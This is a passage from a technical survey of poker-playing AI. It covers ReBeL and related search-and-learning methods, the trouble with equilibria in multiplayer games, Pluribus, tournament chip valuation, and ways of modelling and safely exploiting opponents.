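AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and go, searches both while it learns and while it plays. Each search produces better data for the network, which then improves the next search. DeepStack's network learned from random situations instead, and Pluribus did not search at all during training, according to Meta AI. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues introduced at Facebook in 2020, applied AlphaZero's approach to games with hidden information.

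ReBeL treats a public belief state as its position. This state consists of what both players can see and the probability that each player holds each possible hand, which is the idea behind the imaginary referee in the first section. Suppose that in Kuhn poker the first player always checks with a jack or queen and checks with a king two thirds of the time. After a check, the state contains the following probabilities.

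| Card | First player holds it | Second player holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 37.5% | 31.25% |
| Queen | 37.5% | 31.25% |
| King | 25% | 37.5% |

The second player has not acted yet, but is now more likely to have the king because the first player is less likely to have it. If the first player always checked with a king, all six probabilities would be one third, and this would be a different state with a different value.

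Because every public belief state has a single value in a two-player zero-sum game, a program could in theory search these states as if they were chess positions. However, each move would then consist of a probability for every action with every card, which comes to 156 numbers in the referee game, with its 52 cards and three actions. ReBeL instead uses CFR to solve the ordinary form of the game a few actions deep. CFR requires a value for each hand, so the network estimates one for every hand that either player could hold.

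ReBeL trains this network by playing against itself:

1. Build a subgame that starts at the current public belief state and extends a few actions ahead.
2. Run CFR on the subgame, using the network for the values where it stops.
3. Store the values that CFR finds for the starting state as a training example.
4. Pick one CFR iteration at random and use that iteration's strategies to choose a state at the end of the subgame. Some of the time, one player acts at random, so that training also covers unusual play.
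5. Repeat from the new state until the hand ends.

Training uses a randomly chosen iteration because CFR needs good values throughout the run. If training followed only the final strategies, the network would never learn about the states that come up in earlier iterations.

The same random choice also solves a problem in real play. ReBeL's calculation of the ranges depends on both players knowing each other's strategies, but a real opponent doesn't announce theirs. In the doubled-scissors game, suppose CFR gives the first player a mix of 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. A second player who trusts these figures should always throw paper, and a first player who expects this will always throw scissors.

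ReBeL instead assumes that the players used the strategies from a random iteration. Different iterations lead to different replies, and the opponent cannot know which one ReBeL picked. ReBeL may settle on rock with certainty in a given game, as long as this happens 40% of the time. Brown and colleagues proved that with an accurate network and enough iterations, play is close to equilibrium on average. They say that earlier safe methods hurt performance in practice, so every previous program that searched, including DeepStack and Libratus, used unsafe search at least in part.

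In a test version of hold'em in which both players check or call through the first two rounds, ReBeL trained by self-play became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful. Brown and colleagues compare training on random states to learning go from boards with stones placed at random. DeepStack had made such training work by using buckets and by drawing its situations from distributions based on expert knowledge.

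Training ReBeL still took a lot of computing power. One machine trained the network, and up to 128 machines, with eight graphics processors each, generated the data. Once trained, ReBeL took less than two seconds per hand on average and never more than five seconds for a decision. It beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/hand and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4, where the ranges are one standard error. Its margin over Baby Tartanian8 was only slightly larger than Modicum's.

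ReBeL trained with varying chip counts and bet sizes, so it could also adapt to new ones within seconds. Brown and colleagues withheld the poker code partly because this adaptability would have made it useful to cheats, but they released a version for the game Liar's Dice.

The main limit on ReBeL is the size of the belief state, because its network needs an input for every possible hand or other hidden situation. A hold'em player has at most 1,326 possible hands, but Recon Chess, where players cannot see most of the opponent's moves, would require far too many inputs.

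### Student of Games

ReBeL decides in advance how far ahead each subgame extends. Schmid and colleagues' *Student of Games* (2021) describes a program that lets the subgame grow during the calculation, so it can look further ahead along some lines of play than others. Its search alternates between using CFR to update the regrets in the current tree and simulating play from the current position to add new positions where the simulations lead. The network supplies the values where the tree ends and suggested probabilities for each action.

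Self-play provides two kinds of training data:

- **Belief states from the search.** The program records states for which CFR needed an estimate from the network, then solves them separately. The results train the network's values.
- **Complete games.** These train the suggested action probabilities.

Both kinds come from play that the program generates, as in ReBeL, but the separate solving covers states that the search considered and the game never reached. The design works for games with and without hidden information, and *PokaiTrainer* (2026) uses a closely related design for competitive Pokémon battles.

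### Faster training and learning during play

By 2026, planning during a hand no longer required a supercomputer, since Li and Huang's parallel solver runs on a desktop machine. Training still took more computation, and the same researchers worked on speeding it up. The title of their TurboReBeL paper, which Li and colleagues cite, gives a 250-fold acceleration of belief learning. Li and Huang also used an accelerated method to train the network in their parallel solver.

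All the programs above build the subgame explicitly and keep a table of regrets for it, which is impossible when there are too many hidden situations to list. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, replace the table with a neural network. The blueprint is a network trained in advance by reinforcement learning. During play, the program trains it further on simulated games that start from the current situation.

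A second network, similar in design to a language model, generates those starting situations one action at a time from what the program has observed, so the program doesn't have to list them all. The program also trains this network during play, because the likely situations change as the strategy changes.

The safe version keeps the opponent's choice between entering the subgame and taking a payoff, without writing out the enlarged subgame. A small temporary network learns how often the opponent should enter with each hand. The more often the opponent would enter, the more a simulated game counts in training.

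Kubicek and colleagues also found a form of protection that doesn't need the extra choice. Their training method penalises strategies that move away from a reference strategy, here the blueprint. They proved that if the reference stays fixed, then

```
new exploitability  ≤  ε + R√(4ε/η)
```

where ε is the blueprint's exploitability, R measures the size of the payoffs, and η is the strength of the penalty. With R = 1 and η = 0.25, a blueprint with an exploitability of 0.01 could get as bad as 0.41, while one at 0.0001 could reach only about 0.04. The limit is loose, but it tightens as the blueprint improves. It applies when the program retrains its strategy for the whole game. If the program retrains only for one subgame, its exploitability in the full game can exceed the limit.

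In small games, including Leduc hold'em, every method they tried improved a weak blueprint, and the safe version usually improved it the most. With the strongest blueprints in Leduc and the card game Goofspiel, the safe version made play slightly worse. They suggest that the networks' estimates were too noisy and that training stopped too early, since the guarantee applies only once training has converged.

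In larger games, the researchers could only compare win rates. A program that trained during play won more than 80% of its Battleship games against an opponent that did not, and the unsafe version frequently beat the safe one. After each game, the program discards what it learned, because changing the network for one situation made it play worse in others.

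## What changes with more than two players?

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in two-player (heads-up) poker cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats. This guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, which is how most people play, even in games small enough to solve by hand.

### Why an equilibrium strategy can lose

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players may still gain by changing together. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example with players A, B and C. A can relax or defend. B and C must each attack one of the other two players. A successful attack takes one point from the victim. Attacks fail if A defends, or if B and C attack each other.

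If A relaxes while B and C attack each other, everyone scores zero, and this is an equilibrium. If only B switched to attacking A, B would win a point from A and lose one to C. But if B and C both switch to attacking A, they win a point each and A loses two, even though A has followed an equilibrium strategy throughout.

Players also have to end up in the same equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a point from a different equilibrium, the points are unlikely to be evenly spaced.

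### Three-player Kuhn poker

Both problems occur in three-player Kuhn poker, a very simple game that keeps the stakes and single betting round of the two-player version but has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found a large family of strategy profiles by examining the results of many CFR runs, then proved that they were equilibria. Whether the game has other equilibria remained an open question.

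In all of these equilibria, the first player starts by checking. The second player may then check every card, or sometimes bet the 4 and bluff with weak cards. The second player's average result is the same either way, but bluffing moves money from the first player to the third. The table gives average winnings in ninety-sixths of a chip per hand.

| Strategies | First player | Second player | Third player |
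|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: second player never bets first | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Equilibrium: second player bets a quarter of 1s and half of 4s | −3 | −2 | +5 |
| Same, but the third player's strategy comes from another equilibrium | −2 | −3 | +5 |

The last row comes from a choice that doesn't affect the third player's earnings. After two checks, the third player can bluff with half of the 1s or half of the 2s. In the second row the bluffs are 1s, so the second player sometimes calls with a 2 after the first player folds. In the third row the bluffs are 2s, so a second player who holds the 2 never faces a bluff, and every such call loses. The second player now loses the amount the first player previously lost.

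Some equilibrium strategies are safer than others. The second player can avoid this loss by bluffing equally often with the 1 and the 2 and never making that call. But Szafron and colleagues show that this works only if the other players also use strategies from the same family. Equilibrium strategies in the two-player game don't depend on such a condition.

### Computing equilibria, and using CFR without a proof

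Equilibria are also much harder to find. With three or more players the problem is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also quickly solve a large class of problems that no known method solves quickly. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) reports that the best exact method solves three-player Kuhn poker, which uses a four-card deck, in 1.1 seconds. With a fifth card, the same method found no solution in eight hours, although each player's information sets only increase from 16 to 20. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the method could not solve even the four-card game in 24 hours, but solved it quickly once the researchers removed obviously bad actions.

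Researchers use CFR for games with more than two players, although the proof that it reaches a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, CFR still reduces each player's average regret towards zero, but this guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy.

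The strategies in these combinations can depend on each other. During self-play, for example, one player might bluff mainly in iterations where another folds too much. A program that uses only its own average strategy in a real game loses that coordination, so the strategy may do worse there than in self-play.

In practice the loss is often small. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that in three-player Kuhn poker, CFR found strategies from which no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips by changing alone. That is close to equilibrium, but still about a fifth of what the second player loses per hand in equilibrium. In the five-card game, Ganzfried found that CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then got significantly worse. A new method that directly reduces the players' possible gains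 from deviating improved more slowly but steadily, and ended at 0.0016.

MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for CFR's success. Suppose that a player's winnings are almost the sum of separate contests against each opponent, with an error of at most δ. Suppose also that the strategies learned in self-play are almost in equilibrium in each of these contests, so that nobody could gain more than γ in any of them. With n players, facing new opponents then costs a player at most

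```
(n − 1)γ + 2δ
```

MacQueen and Wright tested this on three-player Leduc hold'em, where δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a limit on losses of about 0.026 on the game's payoff scale. Measured losses averaged about two-fifths of that limit. However, the new opponents were strategies from other runs of the same algorithm, and an opponent who plays very differently could cause larger losses. They conjecture that multiplayer hold'em has the same structure when good players play it, but the full game is too large to check.

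### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, the program that beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, built its blueprint strategy by playing six copies of itself against each other with Monte Carlo CFR. The blueprint allows between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision. In each betting round after the first, it sorts the cards into 200 buckets.

Pluribus normally follows the blueprint only in the first round. From the flop onwards, it searches for a better strategy in these steps:

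1. It estimates every player's range, including its own as an outsider would see it. To do this, it assumes that the others play as its own calculations say they should.
2. It builds a subgame that starts at the beginning of the current betting round. On the flop, with more than two players in the hand, the subgame stops at the next card or after the second raise, whichever comes first. Later subgames run to the end of the hand.
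3. Where the subgame stops early, each remaining player chooses one of four strategies for the rest of the hand.
4. It solves the subgame with CFR for every hand it might hold, and only then picks an action for the hand it has.

One of the four strategies is the blueprint itself. The other three each multiply the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version that favours folding has proportions of 100 : 60 : 20, so it folds 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%.

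Modicum, the earlier two-player program that used this idea, gave only the opponent a choice. Brown and Sandholm found that this made the searching player too defensive, so Pluribus gives every player a choice, including itself.

The fourth step keeps the program's play balanced. Pluribus works out its whole range first, so it can bet enough weaker hands that opponents cannot simply fold.

The first step makes this an unsafe search, because the opponents may not have played as assumed. Pluribus reduces the risk by starting each search at the beginning of the round. It keeps fixed the actions it has already taken with its actual hand, but allows for opponents having changed strategy earlier in the round. Brown and Sandholm preferred unsafe search partly because it is about four times as fast at a six-player table, where players fold most hands at their first decision and the program can ignore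 those hands afterwards.

The blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 of cloud computing. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, compared with 100 for Libratus, and took between one and 33 seconds per search. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

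### Does this make equilibrium theory unnecessary?

Brown and Sandholm gave up equilibrium as the goal for six-player poker and aimed for a program that consistently beats people. They succeeded, although Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who was not involved, says in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had been unclear whether two-player techniques would be enough at the highest professional level. Their success might suggest that multiplayer poker can do without equilibrium theory.

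The match doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Pluribus faced only 15 professionals in all, and the organisers told those who played it as a group not to collude. In the other format, one person played against five copies of Pluribus, which could not deliberately collude because they did not know who their opponents were. Nobody tested what happens when two players work together against a third, as B and C do against A.

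Much of the play also took place between two players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the bluffing game Liar's Poker, points out that a large share of no-limit hold'em hands have only two players left after the first betting round. From then on, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the two-player theory applies. In Liar's Poker, everyone stays in until the end, and it is unclear how well programs like Pluribus would do at it.

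Pluribus also relies heavily on methods from two-player equilibrium theory, including CFR and the choice of strategies at the end of a search. The match is good evidence that these methods can work at a six-player table, even though nothing guarantees that they will. It is much weaker evidence that they would work against opponents who cooperate, or in games that do not quickly reduce to two players.

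### When chips are not money

In a tournament, a hand is not zero-sum even after all but two players have folded. Players keep their chips from one hand to the next, and prizes depend on the order in which players go out. If three players have 15 chips each and the prizes are $750,000, $250,000 and nothing, each player's position is worth $333,333 on average.

Now two of them bet everything on an even chance. The winner has 30 of the 45 chips. If the chance of finishing first equals a player's share of the chips, the winner's position is worth

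```
2/3 × $750,000 + 1/3 × $250,000 = $583,333
```

An even gamble for that amount is worth only $291,667, so each player who takes it loses about $42,000 on average. The third player, who stays out of the hand, gains over $83,000. To justify the risk, a player needs a 57% chance of winning the hand.

Poker players usually make this calculation with the Independent Chip Model (ICM). It sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for second place, and so on. With stacks of 36, 5 and 4, the smallest stack has 9% of the chips but is worth 16% of the prize money. ICM uses only the stack sizes, so it doesn't account for who has to post the next blind.

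Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, measured how much this costs. They used a three-player tournament with 45 chips, blinds of 1 and 2, and the prizes above, in which players may only fold or go all-in. The chips can be divided among the seats in 946 ways, few enough to compute a value for each division from the tournament itself. Their program solves a hand from every division, using rough values for what follows, then updates the values and repeats. With equal stacks, the program values the dealer's seat at $341,568 and the big blind's at $322,973, while ICM gives $333,333 for both.

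The difference affects decisions. Suppose the dealer has 36 chips, the player in the small blind has 5, and the player in the big blind has 4. If the dealer folds, the player in the small blind can fold or go all-in.

| Result for the small blind | Computed value | ICM value |
|---|---|---|
| Folds, keeps 4 chips | $144,825 | $158,333 |
| All-in, called, wins | $350,948 | $350,000 |
| All-in, called, loses, keeps 1 chip | $54,140 | $40,090 |

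By these figures, a small blind who is sure to be called needs to win 31% of the time according to the computed values but 38% according to ICM, so ICM makes folding look better than it is. Li and Huang found 319 combinations of position and hand in which the ICM strategy folds at least half the time, even though going all-in is better by the computed values whatever the opponent does.

They then compared a strategy built on the computed values with one built on ICM. Each took the same seat against the same opponents. The table gives the first strategy's average advantage in prize money per hand.

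| Opponents | Positions tested | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, using the computed values | all 946 | $214 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 120 | $1,069 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 120 | $997 |
| All-in with the best 60% of hands | all 946 | $258 |
| All-in with the best 10% of hands | all 946 | −$101 |

The first result was almost bound to favour the new strategy, because Li and Huang scored both strategies with the values it was built to maximise. When they scored with ICM values instead, the ICM strategy came out ahead. In a fairer test, they played the tournaments to the end, which took about ten hands each. The new strategy won $938 more per tournament on average, with a standard error of $18.

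The two language models acted as opponents and received only the rules, the visible state of the game and their own cards. The figures in their rows are larger partly because Li and Huang chose 120 positions in which the two strategies disagreed. These figures compare the two strategies and do not measure how well the models play.

The computed values are not guaranteed to come from an equilibrium either. Li and Huang checked that no player could gain more than $365 by changing strategy for a single hand, but a player might gain more by changing strategy over several hands. The results also depended on the rough values used to start the calculation. Of the 1,485 values they compared, 171 differed by at least $2,500 between versions, although every version still beat ICM on average.

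The new strategy did worse than ICM against the most cautious opponents, but the difference was small compared with how far both fell short of the best possible reply. Against a player who goes all-in with only the best 10% of hands, the ICM strategy earned $9,860 less per hand than that reply.

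## How can a program learn and exploit an opponent's habits?

In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play wins nothing on average from the "maniac", who bets and calls too much, or the "nit", who does both too little. A best response wins a quarter of a chip per hand from either. To win that much, a program has to learn how the opponent plays and then give up some of the safety of equilibrium play.

The Alberta researchers who built the early hold'em programs thought opponent modelling was unavoidable. In *Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) argued that a player who adjusts to weak opponents will always win more from them than one who plays a game-theoretic solution. The best-known later programs, from Cepheus to Pluribus, nevertheless aimed at equilibrium or something close to it, which needs no model of the opponent. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information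 Games*, Ganzfried (2025) says opponent modelling has so far had "quite limited" effectiveness in these games.

### Loki's table of likely hands

Loki, the first of the Alberta programs, played limit hold'em at full tables. For each opponent, it gave every possible pair of private cards a weight between 0 and 1, which estimated how likely the opponent would be to play that hand the way they had so far. Dividing each weight by the total gave the opponent's range.

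The first weights come from how often the opponent folds, calls and raises before the flop. If an opponent calls with 30% of hands, Loki gives a weight of 0.5 to the hand at that cut-off in a ranking of starting hands. Much better hands get 1 and much worse ones get 0.01. No weight is zero, so the betting never leads Loki to rule out a hand completely.

After each later action, Loki multiplies every weight by a new factor. It scores each hand from 0 to 1, based on its present strength and its chance of improving. Suppose the opponent's record suggests a cut-off of about 0.6 for betting, give or take 0.2. The factor is then

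```
(score − 0.4) / 0.4,   but never below 0.01 or above 1
```

Billings and colleagues give an example in which the opponent calls before the flop and bets after a flop of 3♥ 4♣ J♥.

| Opponent's hand | Weight before the bet | Score | Factor | Weight after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A♣ J♣ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A♣ Q♦ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5♥ 2♥ | 0.20 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
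| J♣ 4♥ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Q♠ T♠ | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A queen and ten were a good starting hand, but this flop doesn't help them, so an opponent who bets is very unlikely to hold them. A jack and four now make two pair, but few players would have called with them before the flop.

A year later, *Using Probabilistic Knowledge and Simulation to Play Poker* (Billings, Peña and colleagues, 1999) replaced the cut-off with probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each hand. If a pair of aces has a weight of 0.7 and the program expects an opponent with aces to call 20% of the time and raise 80%, a call reduces the weight to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

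The new version also used the table to choose its own actions. In each trial, it dealt every opponent random cards according to the weights and played out the rest of the hand twice, once after calling and once after raising. After many trials, it picked the action with the highest average result, counting a fold as zero. The accuracy of these averages depends on how accurate the table and the assumed betting habits are.

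### Models of individual players

Loki could make the same assumptions about every opponent or keep separate statistics for each one. According to Papp (1998), it blended an opponent's statistics with default values until it had 20 observations of a given kind of situation. It did not use the cards opponents showed at the end of a hand.

In one test, a copy of Loki with individual opponent models played 100,000 hands against nine copies of a basic version that did not adjust its weights after the flop. It won about $5,000 with a $2 big blind, or 25 mbb/hand. This was an easy test because the nine opponents all played the same way and never adapted.

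Human players are less predictable. *Improved Opponent Modeling in Poker*, by Davidson, Billings and colleagues, reported in 2000 on Loki's successor, Poki, which played people online for no money. They trained a neural network to predict a player's next action from 19 facts about the situation. It was right 81% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the old statistics. Two facts that the old statistics lacked were especially useful: the player's previous action and the amount that player last had to call. Adding them to the old system raised its accuracy to 72%. The table shows approximate winnings in mbb/hand.

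| Poki's model of its opponents | Entry-level games | Advanced games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| The same for everyone | 80 | 50 |
| Individual, old statistics | 90 | 90 |
| Individual, with the two added facts | 220 | 80 |

The improved model more than doubled Poki's winnings from weaker players but brought no clear gain against stronger ones. Davidson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a run of bad cards and estimate the true figure in the advanced games at 120 or more. They also found that the new model interpreted opponents' actions too literally, so strong players could trick it by calling with a very good hand and raising only in a later round. In many runs, Poki's win rate fell noticeably after about 5,000 hands, which suggests regular players had learned its habits.

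### What a few shown hands can prove

Suppose an opponent makes a pot-sized bet on the river, and the program holds a hand that beats only a bluff. In equilibrium, a third of such bets are bluffs. The program can use a Beta(1, 2) distribution as its initial estimate of how often this opponent bluffs. This distribution has a mean of 1/3 and works like a record of one bluff and two winning hands seen before the match.

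The program then calls twelve of these bets and sees six bluffs. The updated distribution is Beta(7, 8), with an average of 7/15. A call wins two pots against a bluff and loses one against a winning hand, so the expected profit is

```
7/15 × 2 − 8/15 × 1 = 0.4 pots per call
```

Equilibrium play calls only half of these bets and earns 0.2 pots per bet, so always calling doubles the profit. But if the opponent stops bluffing, every call loses a full pot. Even if the opponent never changes, twelve hands are weak evidence. The updated distribution still leaves a 15% chance that fewer than a third of the bets are bluffs, in which case always calling loses money.

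This evidence builds up slowly. If the program calls half the time, it must face about 24 bets of this kind to see the opponent's cards twelve times, which may take hundreds of hands. The evidence is also biased, because opponents never show the weak hands they fold.

A program can learn something about an opponent's habits even from hands in which the opponent's cards are never shown. Suppose the opponent should have a winning hand 40% of the time and always bets it, but bets 75% of the time overall. Then 35 of every 75 bets, or 7/15, must be bluffs.

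Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, combine both kinds of evidence. Their program starts with 1,000 possible strategies for the opponent, drawn at random from its initial beliefs. After each hand, it multiplies the weight of each strategy by the probability that the strategy would have produced what the program saw:

```
cards shown:   probability of the opponent's actions with those cards
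cards hidden:  the same probability, averaged over all the cards
               the opponent could have held
```

The program can then play the best response to the whole weighted collection, to the most probable strategy, or to one strategy drawn at random according to the weights. The last option, known as Thompson sampling, makes the program try different responses and so see more of the opponent's play.

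In Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game, the choice among the three methods hardly mattered. Within 20 hands, one of the 1,000 strategies outweighed all the others, so all three methods responded to much the same opponent. The program's winnings over 200 hands were good, but its opponents came from the same distribution as its initial beliefs, which is the most favourable test possible.

A program playing full hold'em will almost never see the same information set twice, so it has to apply what it learns in one situation to others. Southey and colleagues had an expert describe whole strategies with ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs compared with equilibrium play. Seeing one bluff then changes the program's predictions for every situation. Over 200 hands, their program did about as well as Vexbot, an earlier Alberta program that relied on observed frequencies alone.

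In Leduc hold'em, a few unlucky showdowns could lead Vexbot to estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand in some situation. It then folded there almost every time, so it never saw the hands that would have corrected the estimate. Initial beliefs like those in the Beta example reduce this danger because they keep a few hands from determining the estimate.

### Trusting a model only in part

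A best response relies completely on its model of the opponent, and it can fail badly against anyone else. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, observed seven poker programs, usually for about five million hands each, and computed a best response to each within an abstraction of limit hold'em. One program, A60, was so weak that the best response to it won 2,170 mbb/hand, yet A60 beat the best responses to the other six programs.

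A restricted Nash response is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow a model of its habits with probability p and may otherwise play anything. The program does not know whether the opponent is following the model in a given hand. With p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

The river example shows what p does. In 100 hands, the modelled opponent bets 40 winning hands and 35 bluffs. In the worst case for a player who always calls, the opponent bluffs only when following the model. Calls then win two pots against each of 35p bluffs and lose one pot against each of 40 winning hands, so always calling makes a profit only if

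```
70p > 40,   which means   p > 4/7
```

If p is lower, the opponent can use the free hands to bring the total down to the equilibrium level of 20 bluffs, so the program should keep calling half the time. In this small game, the response switches suddenly from equilibrium play to always calling as p rises. A full poker game has many decisions, so a program can exploit the most profitable mistakes first and take larger risks only at higher values of p.

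Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy can win more against the model without being more exploitable. They chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/hand in the abstraction, then played the responses in the full game. The averages below cover eight opponents, including the target, and all figures are in mbb/hand.

| Target | Near-equilibrium program wins from target | Best response: from target | Best response: average | Restricted response: from target | Restricted response: average |
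|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

Each restricted response won more from its target than the near-equilibrium program did, and avoided the heavy losses that most of the best responses suffered against other opponents. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 mbb/hand against all eight opponents, about as much as most of the restricted responses, so a program that doesn't know whom it is playing gains little from using a single restricted response.

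Restricted responses also need a lot of data. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, built models from 100 to a million observed hands. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and also less profitable against the real opponent, largely because the model defaulted to predicting a call in situations the program had never observed.

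The data-biased response sets the amount of trust separately for each information set. In one version, the opponent must follow the model there with probability

```
maximum trust × n / (n + s)
```

where n is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act at that information set, and s is a constant. If n is zero, the program ignores the model and prepares for the worst.

In Bayesian terms, with a maximum trust of 1, this formula gives the strategy with the best worst-case result over all initial beliefs worth at most s observations. The Beta(1, 2) belief from the river example is worth three observations, so after twelve shown bets the observed share of bluffs, one half, gets a weight of 12/15. If the remaining weight goes to the most harmful belief, that the opponent never bluffs, the estimate is 40% bluffs and a call still earns 0.2 pots. After six shown bets with three bluffs,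 the estimate would be one third, and calling would just break even.

In Johanson and Bowling's tests, data-biased responses built from 100 or 1,000 observed hands won only slightly more than equilibrium play, but they were also only slightly more exploitable. All the observed hands showed both players' cards, whereas real opponents do not reveal their cards in every hand.

### Choosing among prepared strategies

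A program can prepare several strategies in advance and learn during the match which one works, instead of building a model of its opponent as it plays. Johanson and colleagues tested this with four restricted responses. A rule called UCB1 adds each strategy's average result so far to a bonus that favors strategies it has seldom tried, then picks the strategy with the highest total. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that had not been used to prepare the strategies, this mixture won more than the near-equilibrium program, while a mixture of four best responses did poorly.

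Alberta's Polaris also had several fixed strategies, including near-equilibrium ones, and could switch between them during a match. In 2007 it played four 500-hand matches against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Only one match used a version that learned which style to play, and Polaris lost that match. The 2008 version had stronger strategies and was better at learning which to use.

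Choosing from a short list needs less data than estimating thousands of probabilities, but winnings are a noisy guide. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of a single hand at about 6 big blinds. If a program tries four strategies for 250 hands each, luck typically moves each average by

```
6 / √250 ≈ 0.38 big blinds = 380 mbb/hand
```

This is larger than most of the differences between strategies in the table above. A program can quickly detect that a strategy wins 1,000 mbb/hand from a very weak opponent, but it may need tens of thousands of hands to detect an advantage of 50 mbb/hand.

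Whether exploiting opponents' habits is worthwhile also depends on how a competition chooses its winner. One event in the annual computer competition ranked programs by total winnings. Johanson and Bowling report that in two successive years, the winner lost to some opponents but took enough from the weakest programs to finish first. A program that only has to avoid losing to each opponent has much less reason to take the risks that come with exploiting them.

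### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All these compromises carry some risk of loss. In 2015, Ganzfried and Sandholm concluded that a program can exploit an opponent and still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match if it risks only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes.

In Kuhn poker, an opponent who opens with a bet on the queen loses a sixth of a chip on average against equilibrium play, and three such bets lose half a chip. The best response to the nit has an exploitability of half a chip per hand, so the player can safely use it for one hand after those three bets. If the opponent was setting a trap, the player loses only what it gained from those mistakes. The player can't count chips won by luck, because an opponent who made no mistakes may win them back. If the cards stay hidden, the player has to assume the smallest mistake consistent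 with the betting.

This rule doesn't help against the maniac or the nit. They make only frequency mistakes, which lose nothing against equilibrium play, so a player following the rule never gains anything from them to risk. A strictly safe player therefore cannot win the quarter of a chip per hand that exploiting them would earn.

The calculation also requires a known equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that researchers have mostly applied safe exploitation to small games, because programs for no-limit hold'em have only approximate equilibria from abstractions. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the usual standard is too strict for such programs, which are already exploitable. Their standard requires only that exploiting an opponent not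 make a program more exploitable than it would otherwise be. Their method works on the subgame the players have reached, so the program doesn't have to solve the whole game again each time its model of the opponent changes.

### Acting only on confirmed habits

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add two checks to the data-biased response: the program must first confirm a habit statistically, and then measure the risk of the strategy it plans to use. Their method has five steps:

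1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations. Leduc hold'em has 12 such groups.
2. Calculate a confidence sequence for each frequency, meaning a range that remains valid however often the program checks it. A habit counts only if the whole range lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
3. Build a model that assumes the smallest deviation within that range. If equilibrium play raises 20% of the time and the range is 45% to 65%, the model uses 45%.
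4. Compute responses with different amounts of trust in the model.
5. Calculate the exact exploitability of each response, and reject any that exceeds a fixed budget.

The last step protects the program even if the model is wrong, because a finished strategy's exploitability doesn't depend on the model that produced it. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses confidence sequences for a different purpose, to decide when a match has provided enough evidence to tell which player is stronger.

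Li and Huang tested the method against 24 artificial Leduc opponents for 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the opponents had one or two glaring mistakes, and the others deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the hands, and the highest exploitability of any strategy used, both in chips per hand.

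| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of all hands, equilibrium play in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confirmed habits with a risk budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Data-biased response, trust fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Test a habit in a few hands, exploit it fully once winnings confirm it | 0.034 | not certified |

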